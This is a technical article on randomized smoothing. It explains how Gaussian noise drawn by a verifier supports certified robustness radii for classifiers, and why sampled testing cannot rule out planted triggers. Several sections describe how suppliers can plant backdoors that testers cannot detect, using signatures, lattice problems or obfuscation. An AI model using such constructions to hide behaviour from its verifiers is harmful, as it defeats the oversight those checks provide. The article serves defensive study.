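# Randomized smoothing: why noise drawn by the verifier gives a sound statistical certificate, and what the certificate leaves uncovered

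## What a robustness certificate says and who takes part in issuing it

Randomized smoothing makes the output of a machine-learning classifier provably stable under small changes to its input. A computer makes many copies of the input, adds fresh random noise to each, runs the classifier on all of them and returns the most frequent answer. Whoever counts the answers can then issue a certificate, a statement that the most frequent answer stays the same for every input within a stated distance of the original. Researchers developed the method between 2017 and 2019, mainly for image classifiers. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) lists it with adversarial training and formal verification among the few defences that have held up against deliberate manipulation of inputs.

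### Classifiers, adversarial examples and backdoors

A classifier is a function that maps a list of numbers to a label. For an image, the numbers are the brightness values of the pixels, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. A greyscale picture from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, is a list of 784 numbers, and a digit classifier maps that list to one of ten labels. A colour photograph of 299 by 299 pixels has three numbers per pixel, or 268,203 numbers. Most image classifiers are neural networks, which compute a score for every label and return the highest-scoring one.

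An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took photographs that the image classifier AlexNet labelled correctly and used optimisation to search for the smallest change that would alter the label. The altered photographs were hard to tell from the originals by eye, and AlexNet labelled every one in the paper's illustration an ostrich.

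*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a weighted sum to explain how changes too small to see can alter a classifier's answer. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of n input numbers by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker shifts every number by the same tiny amount, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. Every shift then increases the sum, and the total increase is the tiny amount times n times the average absolute weight. The total therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though no single pixel changes visibly. In the paper's demonstration, shifting each value by 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record, changed the answer of the network GoogLeNet.

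Adversarial examples exploit accidents of training, whereas a backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone has planted in the model. A trigger is a change to the input that activates the backdoor and produces the answer the attacker chose. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a classifier that read digits accurately except when a small "x" appeared in the corner of the image. They also built a street-sign classifier that mistook a stop sign for a speed-limit sign when it had a yellow Post-it note on it. On clean images, the sign classifier lost less than 1% of its accuracy.

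### Measuring a change

A claim about "small" changes needs a measure of size. The ℓ2 norm of a change is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each number. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019), which gave the method its present name, illustrates the scale with examples. A change of ℓ2 norm 1 could move one pixel value across its whole range of 255 steps, ten pixel values by 80 steps each, or a thousand by 8 steps each.

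Drawing an "x" in the corner of a digit image by turning five black pixels white is a change with norm √5, or about 2.2. Changing each of the 268,203 numbers in the colour photograph by 1/255 gives a norm of about 2.0. Anyone would see the "x", but the change to the photograph is invisible, so the norm is only a rough guide to visibility.

The norm ball of radius R around an input is the set of all inputs within distance R of it. Under the ℓ2 norm, this is a disc for inputs of two numbers and a solid ball for inputs of three, and the same definition applies to inputs of 784 or 268,203 numbers. Under the ℓ∞ norm, distance is the largest change to any single number, so the balls are cubes.

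### Supplier, verifier and attacker

Training a large classifier takes computing power and skill that many organisations lack, so they order a model from outside or download one. The supplier, who trained or delivered the model, may be dishonest. The verifier tests the model before anyone relies on it. The attacker later changes inputs to get a particular answer. Gu and colleagues describe the usual test, in which the buyer measures the model's accuracy on labelled data kept back from the supplier and accepts the model if the accuracy reaches a target. A backdoored model passes this test as long as the supplier keeps its accuracy on ordinary inputs high.

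*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the hypothetical example of a bank that orders a loan classifier from an outside firm. The classifier reads a customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount, and approves or refuses the loan. If the firm has planted a backdoor, it can sell a "profile-cleaning" service that tells each customer how to adjust the last few bits of the requested amount to get approved. The supplier and the attacker work together and share a secret backdoor key, from which they can compute a trigger for any customer. Goldwasser and colleagues prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a supplier can plant a backdoor such that nobody without the key can feasibly find even one input on which the tampered model and the original differ.

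The bank, as verifier, therefore wants a claim that covers inputs it never tries, because even a tiny ball contains too many to test. For example, if each pixel of an MNIST digit with 256 grey levels either stays the same or moves by one level, there are 2⁷⁸⁴ possible changes, a number with 237 digits, and all of them have an ℓ2 norm of at most 0.11.

### The smoothed classifier

Smoothing makes such a claim possible by changing what the claim is about. Call the model as the supplier delivered it the base classifier, f. The smoothed classifier, g, returns the class that f gives most often when Gaussian noise is added to the input:

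g(x) = the class c that maximises P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε follows the distribution N(0, σ²I).

N(0, σ²I) means that each number in the input gets independent noise from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the noise level. Suppose the verifier makes 1,000 noisy copies of a photograph of a stop sign, and f calls 930 of them "stop", 50 "yield" and 20 "speed limit", so "stop" wins the vote. The definition of g uses exact probabilities, which nobody can compute for a neural network. The observed share, 0.93, is therefore an estimate of the top-class probability, p_A, which is the chance that f returns its most frequent class under the noise.

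A certificate for the input x then has this form:

g(x + δ) = g(x) for every change δ with ℓ2 norm below R.

The distance R, called the certified radius, grows with the noise level and the top-class probability. The noise is far larger than the changes it guards against. On a 224 by 224 colour image, noise at level 0.5 has a typical ℓ2 norm of about 194, while Cohen and colleagues report radii of 1 and 2 for that level. They suggest that the noise drowns out the much smaller hostile change.

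Two limits follow from the form of the statement. It guarantees the same answer throughout the ball, which is of little use if the answer at the centre is wrong. It also applies only to g, so the base classifier f may still have adversarial examples and triggers inside the ball. The certificate therefore does not protect a bank that obtains it and then goes back to running f on single inputs.

### What kind of claim this is

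An attack test that finds nothing is much weaker than a certificate, because it covers only the attacks that were run, whereas a certificate covers every change below the stated size, including those that a future attack would find. In *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification*, Cao and Gong (2017) proposed an early voting defence that samples points uniformly from a small cube around the input and takes the majority label. A strong attack that had always succeeded against an ordinary MNIST classifier succeeded less than 20% of the time against this defence, but when the attacker doubled the size of the changes, the success rate rose to as much as 64%. Stronger attacks also keep appearing. NIST describes how one research team defeated ten detection methods and another defeated thirteen published defences. However, the certification procedure sometimes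 declines to certify an input whose answer is stable, so a refusal is not evidence of a weakness.

Certificates can also be deterministic or probabilistic. One deterministic approach works through a network layer by layer, bounding everything a changed input could produce at each layer. If the final bound allows only one label, the certificate is certain to hold. Such methods require access to the network's internal structure, and as of 2019, according to Cohen and colleagues, none had proved feasible on networks large enough for ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Smoothing requires only f's answers, but the verifier must accept a failure probability, α, which is the largest chance that the procedure issues a false certificate for an input. Cohen and colleagues mostly set it at 0.001. This is the risk that the verifier's noise draws happen to make the classifier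 look more robust than it is, not the share of hostile changes that get through. Unless the draws mislead in this way, the certificate holds for every point in the ball, so an attacker gains nothing by trying many of them.

### From a heuristic to a tight bound

Noise was first used as a defence without a guarantee. In *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2017) added Gaussian noise at many points inside a network, during both training and use, and summed the label scores from about ten passes. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, a strong attack cut an unprotected network's accuracy from 92% to under 10%, while the noisy network kept 86%. This was good evidence of robustness to the attack they ran but, like the result for the cube vote, it didn't guarantee robustness to other attacks.

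The first guarantee came out of research on privacy. Differential privacy, a standard for publishing statistics from a database, requires enough randomness that altering one record barely alters the distribution of results. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018) applied this standard to images, treating the image as the database and its pixels as the records. With suitable noise, a change of the permitted size can raise or lower a label's average score only within limits set by a factor K and a small amount t. The top label's score, p₁, cannot fall below (p₁ − t)/K, and the runner-up's score, p₂, cannot rise above K·p₂ + t. No permitted change can alter the winner if the first limit is above the second, that is, if p₁ > K²·p₂ + (1 + K)·t. Lecuyer and colleagues point out that the only uncertainty comes from estimating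 the average scores with a finite number of noise draws, and more draws reduce it. Their system, PixelDP, was the first certified defence to work on ImageNet.

The bound was safe but loose, so the smoothed classifier was always more stable than the certificate guaranteed. Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, improved it with the Rényi divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. For the winner to change, the distribution of votes must shift by at least a minimum divergence, which depends on the top two vote shares. A small enough change to the input shifts the Gaussian noise distribution by less than that minimum, and running f on the noisy copies cannot increase the divergence.

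Cohen and colleagues then proved a radius that is the largest anyone can guarantee from f's vote shares alone. Any change longer than this radius flips the smoothed answer of some base classifier with the same vote shares. For a two-class vote that splits 90 to 10, ignoring estimation error, the formula of Lecuyer and colleagues gives a radius of about 0.39σ, that of Li and colleagues about 1.03σ, and that of Cohen and colleagues 1.28σ. On ImageNet, their best classifier for radius 0.5 was both correct and certified at that radius on 49% of test images, compared with 67% accuracy with no attack.

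The randomized smoothing theorem holds for any base classifier, so a method designed for honestly trained but fragile models also helps against a dishonest supplier. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a similar form of smoothing as a way to neutralise a backdoor without detecting it, though only for triggers below a size that the verifier fixes in advance.

Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as lying in low-probability pockets that random sampling around an input rarely hits. In their MNIST experiments, Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 made the digits nearly unreadable but left 51% of them correctly classified, while adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 left none. Goodfellow and colleagues explained that random noise favours no direction, so its effects on a weighted sum largely cancel. Someone who runs f on 100,000 noisy copies of an image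 and sees the right label every time has therefore learned very little about the worst input nearby. A verifier who issues a smoothing certificate draws the same kind of sample from the same f but makes a claim about every point in a ball, so we need to explain why a finite random sample can support such a claim here when it cannot elsewhere.

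## Why testing a sample of inputs cannot rule out a trigger

### What a clean run of tests proves

Suppose the bank picks 100,000 past loan applications at random, runs the delivered classifier f on them and finds no failure. A failure is any answer that the bank can recognise as wrong. Let q be the share of failing inputs, which is the probability that f fails on one application from the same distribution. If the draws are independent, all n of them come out clean with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. This probability falls as q rises, and it equals α when q = 1 − α^(1/n). A classifier with a failing share that large or larger therefore has at most a chance α of passing. After a clean run the bank can state, with confidence 1 − α, that

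q < 1 − α^(1/n).

For n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, the bound is about 0.0069%, or one application in 14,500. The bound is approximately ln(1/α)/n, so ten times as many tests make it ten times smaller. At 95% confidence it is about 3/n, known from clinical trials as the rule of three. A real classifier also makes ordinary mistakes, so some tests can fail. In that case the bank needs a binomial confidence interval instead, which still only gives an upper limit on the share of applications that fail.

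This statement is sound even if the supplier is dishonest, provided the supplier did not know the test applications in advance. It covers only the share of failures under the distribution the bank sampled and does not establish whether f fails on any particular application. A failing share just under the bound would cause up to 690 errors in ten million ordinary applications, which the bank might accept. But an attacker who knows where the failing inputs lie can submit only those instead of drawing applications at random.

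The failing share can also be far too small for any test on sampled inputs to detect. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) describes a crude backdoor that works like a password. The model misbehaves when the least significant bits of the input match a secret pattern. Suppose the input is a photograph, the pattern has 128 bits, and the lowest bits of ordinary photographs are as random as coin flips. The failing share is then 2⁻¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. A tester who tried a billion random photographs a second for the age of the universe would have roughly one chance in a trillion of hitting the pattern. Yet every photograph has a failing input close by, because matching the pattern takes at most 128 changes of one brightness step each. Together, these changes have an ℓ2 norm of at most about 0.044 when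 brightness is scaled from 0 to 1.

The bank therefore learns almost nothing from a clean run about whether such a trigger exists. A clean run is evidence against a trigger only to the extent that a backdoored model is less likely to pass than one without a backdoor, and over 100,000 tests their chances of passing differ by about 3 × 10⁻³⁴.

### Spot checks of regularity

The bank can also test whether the model's answers are consistent with each other, which requires no correct labels. *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models* (2020) gives the example of loan software that must grant larger loans to people with higher incomes, so that the lender can justify its decisions. Such a function is monotone, meaning that raising an input never lowers the output. Another natural requirement is smoothness, meaning that two nearly identical applications should get nearly the same score. A trigger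 that turns a refusal into an approval by changing a few bits violates smoothness badly, so the bank might hope to catch it by comparing random pairs of similar applications.

Property testing, a branch of theoretical computer science, studies what such spot checks can establish. It usually measures how far a function is from having a property by the smallest share of the function's values that would have to change for it to have that property. *An optimal lower bound for monotonicity testing over hypergrids* (2013) defines the distance to monotonicity this way and calls a function ε-far from monotone if the distance is at least ε. Under the definition in *Boolean function monotonicity testing requires (almost) n^(1/2) queries* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a tester must accept every monotone function with probability at least 2/3 and reject every ε-far function with probability at least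 2/3. It may accept or reject a non-monotone function whose distance is less than ε.

The simplest monotonicity tester picks a random input made of n yes-or-no attributes, switches one attribute from no to yes, and rejects if the output falls from 1 to 0. Chen, De and colleagues (2024) recount in *Relative-error monotonicity testing* that if at least a fraction ε of a function's outputs must change to make it monotone, each such comparison exposes a violation with probability at least ε/n. With 100 attributes and ε = 1%, that probability is at least 1 in 10,000. By the zero-failure bound, about 69,000 comparisons without a violation then give 99.9% confidence that the function is within 1% of monotone. But there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible applications, so the bank may still have to correct some 10²⁸ answers to make the function monotone.

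Changing the answer of a monotone function of 100 attributes on one application can make it non-monotone, but its distance from monotonicity is then at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and each comparison finds the fault with probability at most 2⁻⁹⁹. Better testers have the same limitation. The best known ones need roughly √n queries, and the 2025 lower bound shows that no tester can do much better. They need so few because they may ignore any fault smaller than ε. A tester that must find one hidden faulty answer with probability 2/3, with no clue to its location, has to query two-thirds of all inputs.

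Chen, De and their co-authors discuss a related weakness of the usual distance between functions. A function that outputs 1 on very few inputs is close to the function that always outputs 0, and finding even one of those inputs by queries alone can take a huge number of tries. They therefore measure distance relative to the number of inputs with output 1 and let the tester draw random examples of such inputs. This setup describes a backdoor well if 1 means "the trigger is active", but the bank has no source of random triggered inputs because only the supplier could provide them.

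The standard smoothness condition is the Lipschitz property, which requires the output to change by at most a constant c times the distance between two inputs. Lange, Linder and colleagues (2023), in *Local Lipschitz Filters for Bounded-Range Functions with Applications to Arbitrary Real-Valued Functions*, measure how far a function is from this property by the share of its values that must change to make it Lipschitz, and by the average gap between it and the nearest Lipschitz function. Suppose a credit score between 0 and 1 is perfectly smooth except on a share 2⁻¹²⁸ of applications, where it jumps to 1. Both distances are then at most 2⁻¹²⁸, but an attacker who knows one of those applications can still use it to get a loan.

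Dixit, Jha and Thakurta (2012) stated this exception explicitly in *Testing Lipschitz Property over Product Distribution*, which uses smoothness tests to check whether a program protects the privacy of people in a database. Passing the test supports a privacy guarantee for all databases outside a "bad" set, which has at most a small probability β under the distribution that generates the data. They doubted that anyone could test efficiently for full differential privacy, which allows no bad set, because it is a worst-case requirement. A bank worried about triggers also needs a worst-case guarantee, but such a test may leave the inputs that contain triggers in the bad set.

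### Looking inside the network

Sampling inputs makes no use of the network's weights, which the supplier may have handed over. With the weights, the bank could in principle check whether the delivered network ever differs from an honest reference network. Czumaj and Sohler (2025), in *Property Testing of Computational Networks*, note that two networks can be combined into a third that outputs 0 on every input exactly when the two always agree. They study the problem of deciding whether a network always outputs 0, for small networks with yes-or-no inputs and one hidden layer of ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with 0. Deciding this exactly is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every network. For some networks that are far from computing zero, finding an input with a nonzero output by random trials takes exponentially many trials on average.

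Czumaj and Sohler also give a tester that samples weights instead. The number of weights it reads depends on the accuracy and confidence the user wants, not on the size of the network, and it catches those hard cases. But it has to reject only if more than a share ε of the weights in some layer would have to change to make the network compute zero, or nearly so. A supplier can stay within this tolerance by hiding a backdoor in a few weights, and the network may then pass.

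### Backdoors that no efficient tester can find

A tester could instead choose each input based on earlier answers, or use optimisation to search for failures. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no such strategy is enough to protect the bank in their loan example. They call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the tampered model from an honestly trained one with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some power of the secret key's length, and an advantage is negligible if it shrinks faster than any such power grows.

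Their first theorem relies on digital signatures. A signature is a string of bits that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given message, but anyone with the matching public key can check. The tampered model differs from the original only on inputs that contain a valid signature. A tester who found such an input would have forged a signature, which secure signature schemes make infeasible. The theorem assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. Most of modern cryptography depends on this assumption, though nobody has proved it.

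The result applies to every training procedure, and the tampered model is as accurate as the original on ordinary data. Recording triggered applications helps a bank little, because old signatures do not help anyone forge new ones. Further training may not remove the backdoor, since Goldwasser and colleagues show how a supplier can build a network that later training leaves unchanged. However, the theorem only guarantees that testers who query the model cannot detect the backdoor. Someone who reads the network may notice that it contains a signature check, but they still could not produce an input that activates the backdoor.

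Their second theorem covers testers who receive the complete network and its training data, but only for particular kinds of network. The main case is random Fourier features, a method that builds a network with one hidden layer of cosine units. The weights into that layer are random numbers, and training adjusts only the output weights. The supplier runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. A proof that the supplier followed the training procedure would not reassure the bank unless it also covered where those numbers came from.

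To detect this backdoor, a tester would have to solve problems about finding short vectors in high-dimensional lattices, which are regular grids of points. Cryptographers believe these problems are hard even for quantum computers and base newer encryption standards on them. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar result for ReLU networks with one random hidden layer. It assumes that detecting a faint sparse pattern in random data is hard, which follows from a conjecture about finding hidden cliques in random graphs. Neither result covers deep networks in which training adjusts every layer, and they describe their work as a proof of concept. With their second type of backdoor, unlike the signature version, someone who sees one triggered input beside its original can trigger the backdoor on other inputs.

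### Why the delivered model resists certification

Goldwasser and colleagues infer from these theorems that certification itself has a limit. Suppose a training algorithm returns a perfectly robust classifier, meaning one with no adversarial examples. If the algorithm has an undetectable backdoor, there is also a tampered version of the classifier in which every input has an adversarial example nearby, so any robustness certificate for that version is false.

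Suppose an efficient certifier examines a model and either certifies it or declines. It must certify the perfectly robust model and its backdoored twin at almost the same rate, because otherwise its decisions would reveal the backdoor. If the certifier is sound with failure probability α = 0.001, it certifies the twin at most once in a thousand attempts, so it can certify the robust model at most about that often.

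How widely this argument applies depends on the certifier's access to the model. If the certifier can only query the model, the signature theorem applies and the argument holds for every training procedure. If it can also read the weights, the argument needs a kind of network that can be robust when honestly trained and can also hide a backdoor from someone with full access. Random-feature networks may not meet both conditions. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that an efficient attacker without the key can outperform the key's owner in the lattice-based construction. The same attack must also succeed on the honest network, or it would distinguish that network from the backdoored one. The honest network is therefore not robust either, and a certifier is correct to refuse both.

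Kalavasis and colleagues describe a case that fits the argument better. They assume that a supplier trains a model by any method and then obfuscates it before delivery, for example to protect trade secrets. Obfuscation makes a program very hard to understand without changing its behavior, so a robust model remains robust. If one-way functions and a strong form of obfuscation called indistinguishability obfuscation both exist, the supplier can plant a backdoor that stays hidden even from someone who has all the weights. Seeing triggered inputs does not help an observer make new ones. However, Bogdanov and colleagues describe these constructions as far too inefficient for real use, and a buyer can avoid this case by refusing obfuscated models.

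Bogdanov and colleagues extend undetectability to a class of deep networks. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, the later layers must not stretch or shrink distances too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range. Even a tester with unlimited computing power can barely tell the tampered network from an honest one. Its advantage in telling them apart is at most √(m/n), up to logarithmic factors, where the first layer compresses n numbers into m. For a million numbers compressed into a hundred, √(m/n) is 0.01.

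This backdoor does the opposite of the loan trigger. Its key lets the owner change an input greatly while barely changing the output, which could make a matching system accept two different items as the same. It shows how much a supplier can hide in a deep network, but not that a small change can flip the answer. Bogdanov and colleagues also mention two other constructions from 2026 that are closer to practice. One gives an undetectability result, under a computational assumption, for already-trained image classifiers. The other withstood several defences in experiments, which is weaker evidence than a proof because a new defence might still succeed.

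These impossibility results all concern the model as delivered, so the bank is still free to alter it. Lange and colleagues do this in data privacy, where an outside analyst submits a program and may lie about how smooth it is. Checking the claim exactly is NP-hard, so they put a filter between the program and its user. If the program is smooth, the filter returns the program's own answers. Otherwise, with high probability, it returns the answers of a smooth function close to the program. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, similarly remove backdoors without detecting them, using only queries to the model. Their guarantees depend on assumptions about the true labels, which the supplier cannot influence. Randomized smoothing also replaces the delivered model. It can certify the replacement, g, because g's answer depends only on how often f gives each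 class under the noise, and random sampling can estimate that.

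## From noisy votes to a guaranteed radius

The verifier adds noise to one input, x, and counts f's answers. The certificate also covers x + δ for every small change δ, even though the verifier drew no noise around those points. Cohen and colleagues proved a theorem that justifies this extension using only one number from the votes, the top-class probability p_A. We assume for now that the verifier knows p_A exactly. In practice it has only a lower limit estimated from a sample, but the theorem also holds for a lower limit.

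### Overlapping noise

Noisy copies of x form a cloud centred on x, and noisy copies of x + δ form a cloud of the same shape centred a distance ‖δ‖ away. If ‖δ‖ is small compared with σ, the clouds overlap so much that most noisy images are almost as likely to have come from one centre as the other. The classifier f receives only the noisy image, so its answer cannot depend on which centre the image came from. Votes at x are therefore evidence about votes at x + δ. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) explains that this overlap limits the vote share at x + δ, and that for any model the limits depend only on the vote share at x and the size of δ.

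A short calculation already gives a guarantee. Let Φ(z) be the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, is at most z. For any set of images, the probability that a noisy copy lands in the set differs between the two clouds by at most 2Φ(‖δ‖/(2σ)) − 1. The images on which f answers A are one such set, so A's vote share cannot change by more than that. With σ = 0.25 and ‖δ‖ = 0.1, the limit is 0.16, so if A gets 90% of the vote at x, it gets at least 74% at x + δ.

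This bound is sound but loose. In a two-class vote that A wins with 90%, it guarantees the result only up to a distance of 1.05σ, and no vote share extends the guarantee beyond 1.35σ. It is loose because it allows for the largest shift that any set of images could produce, including sets inconsistent with the share A received at x. A tighter bound covers only the classifiers consistent with the votes.

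### The worst classifier that fits the votes

Suppose there are two classes, A and B, and the verifier knows only that f returns A with probability at least p_A on N(x, σ²I), the cloud around x. Many functions fit this description. If the one that returns A least often on N(x + δ, σ²I) still returns it more than half the time, then A also wins f's vote at x + δ.

A small example shows how to find this worst case. Suppose the noisy images fall into a left, a middle and a right region. The cloud around x puts 50%, 40% and 10% of its copies in them, and the cloud around x + δ puts 20%, 40% and 40%. A classifier that outputs A on the left and middle regions gives A 90% of the vote at x and 60% at x + δ. A classifier that outputs A on the left region, the right region and three quarters of the middle gives A 90% at both points. The worst-case classifier assigns images to A in increasing order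 of how common they are around x + δ relative to how common they are around x, and stops when A's share at x reaches p_A.

This recipe always gives the minimum by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about choosing between two statistical hypotheses. Let X be a noisy copy of x and Y a noisy copy of x + δ, with probability densities μ_X and μ_Y. Let S be the set of images z where the ratio μ_Y(z)/μ_X(z) is at most t, with t chosen so that P(X ∈ S) = p_A. By the lemma, any f with P(f(X) = A) ≥ p_A also has P(f(Y) = A) ≥ P(Y ∈ S).

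To prove it, compare f with the classifier that answers A exactly on S. Let L be the part of S where f answers B, and let G be the part outside S where f answers A. Since f gives A at least p_A of the vote at x, P(X ∈ G) is at least P(X ∈ L). The ratio of the densities is above t everywhere in G and at most t everywhere in L. Hence

P(Y ∈ G) ≥ t · P(X ∈ G) ≥ t · P(X ∈ L) ≥ P(Y ∈ L).

So whatever f loses inside S, it makes up outside S, and A's share at x + δ is at least P(Y ∈ S).

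For two Gaussian clouds the ratio has a simple form:

μ_Y(z)/μ_X(z) = exp( δᵀ(z − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖²/(2σ²) ).

The product δᵀ(z − x) is ‖δ‖ times how far z lies from x in the direction of δ. Nothing else about z affects the ratio, so S contains every image up to some distance along δ and none beyond it. This makes S a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary, here perpendicular to δ. The worst classifier therefore returns A inside S and B outside it.

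Finding its vote share now takes only one dimension. Let s be the position of a noisy image along δ, measured from x. For copies of x, s follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. To give A a share of exactly p_A, the boundary must be at s = σΦ⁻¹(p_A), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 because 90% of standard normal draws are below 1.28. For copies of x + δ, the bell curve has the same width but its mean is ‖δ‖, so A's share is

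Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ).

This is above 1/2 exactly when the expression in the outer brackets is positive, that is, when ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A). The certified radius for two classes is therefore

R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

The argument works for every δ shorter than R, so one value of p_A covers the whole ball. The verifier does not have to search the ball, and covering each point in it adds no further chance of error.

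### How large the radius is

The table gives the radius for four top-class probabilities at noise level 0.25. The last column shows the worst case at a distance of 0.25 from x, which is one standard deviation of the noise.

| p_A | Φ⁻¹(p_A) | R at σ = 0.25 | Lowest possible share for A at distance 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.253 | 0.063 | 23% |
| 0.9 | 1.282 | 0.320 | 61% |
| 0.99 | 2.326 | 0.582 | 91% |
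| 0.999 | 3.090 | 0.773 | 98% |

The certified radius is very small when the majority is narrow, and it is large only when the vote is nearly unanimous. Cutting the dissenting votes from 1% to 0.1% adds only 0.19 to the radius. The radius becomes infinite only if p_A is exactly 1. Because Gaussian noise can reach every part of the input space, this would mean that f returns A almost everywhere.

The 128-bit password trigger changes a photograph by at most 0.044 in norm, which is less than the smallest radius in the table. The "x" of five white pixels in the corner of a digit image has a norm of 2.2, almost three times the largest radius.

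In the formula, the radius grows with σ, but more noise also makes images harder to recognise, which tends to lower p_A. A network trained only on clean images may classify noisy ones badly, because the distributions of natural and noisy images hardly overlap. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained f on noisy images. In *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019), Salman, Yang and colleagues went further and trained f on inputs designed to fool g. With the same certification procedure, their best classifier got 56% of ImageNet test images right with a certified radius of 0.5, up from 49% for Cohen and colleagues.

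The number of pixels does not appear in the formula either, since only the direction of δ matters in the worst case. A fixed radius is a weaker guarantee for a large image than for a small one. Cohen and colleagues point out that high-resolution images stay recognisable under stronger noise, so the verifier can partly compensate by using a larger σ.

### No assumptions about f

The proof uses only one property of f, its vote share at x. The network can therefore have any architecture and weights, and it can contain a signature check or obfuscated code. Its answers can jump at every point, and they can even be random, differing between runs on the same image. The theorem does require that the noise really is Gaussian and that f receives no information about the draws beyond the noisy image.

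A dishonest supplier can still deliver an f that votes for the wrong class, or one whose votes are so divided that the radius is tiny. But if A's true share of the votes at x is 99% under noise of level 0.25, then g cannot change its answer within a distance of 0.58 from x, whatever f the supplier chose.

### More than two classes

With more classes, A can win with less than half the vote, so the verifier also needs a limit on its rivals. Let p_B be the probability of the runner-up, or any upper limit on the probability of each class other than A. The worst case for A is the half-space already described. The worst case for a rival B is a half-space on the opposite side, where the move to x + δ adds as many votes as possible. At x + δ the two shares are

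for A, at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), and for B, at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ).

A stays ahead as long as the first expression is larger, which gives

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

With two classes, p_B = 1 − p_A and the formula reduces to σΦ⁻¹(p_A). If we treat the vote shares of 93%, 5% and 2% in the stop-sign example as exact, the radius at σ = 0.25 is 0.39. If the verifier used only the 93% and assumed the worst case, in which a single rival class has the other 7%, the radius would be 0.37, which is sound but slightly smaller.

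The difference matters more when the vote is split. If A has 40% and four other classes have 15% each, the two-class formula gives no certified radius, while the multi-class formula gives 0.39σ, or about 0.10 at this noise level.

### How fast a vote share can change

A different proof starts from how quickly the vote share changes as the input moves. The maximum rate depends on the share. At 50%, A's share can fall at a rate of up to 40 percentage points per σ of distance. At 99%, the maximum rate is 2.7 points per σ, because few noisy copies then lie near the boundary between the classes, even in the worst case.

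Salman and colleagues remove this unevenness by applying Φ⁻¹ to the share, which turns 50% into 0, 90% into 1.28 and 99% into 2.33. They prove that the rescaled share is Lipschitz with constant 1/σ, so moving the input by ‖δ‖ changes it by at most ‖δ‖/σ. To prove this, they write the share's slope as an average over the noise and ask which f with the given share makes it largest. The answer is again a half-space, which gives a slope of φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ, where p is the share and φ is the height of the standard bell curve. Rescaling the share divides this slope by φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), which leaves 1/σ.

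For each unit of distance, A's rescaled share falls by at most 1/σ and B's rises by at most 1/σ, so the gap between them shrinks by at most 2/σ. The gap therefore stays positive at any distance below (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), which is the certified radius. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) notes that both proofs lead to the same tight certificate.

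Without the rescaling, the guaranteed radius is much smaller. Salman and colleagues also derive a limit on the slope of the share itself, about 0.80/σ, which gives a radius of at most 0.63σ even when the vote is unanimous.

Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, proved the same Lipschitz property independently. They wanted to certify saliency maps, which show how much each pixel contributed to a network's answer, so they needed a result for numbers between 0 and 1 and not just for votes. Their proof replaces each number with a coin flip that comes up 1 with that probability. This leaves the average unchanged and turns the problem back into a vote. The result is a limit in both directions:

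Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ) ≤ average at x + δ ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ‖δ‖/σ),

where p is the average at x. A bank could use this to smooth a credit score. If the average score over noisy copies of an application is 0.90 at noise level 0.25, no change of norm 0.1 can bring it below 0.81 or above 0.95.

### Why a trigger on a few points disappears

Suppose a supplier changes a classifier's answers only on a set T of trigger inputs. At any input x, a vote can change only if the noise moves x into T, so the vote shares of the original and tampered classifiers differ by at most P(x + ε ∈ T). If T is a finite list of points, the difference is zero, because continuous noise has zero probability of landing exactly on one. If that probability is instead one in a million and p_A was 0.99, the radius at σ = 0.25 shrinks by less than 0.00001.

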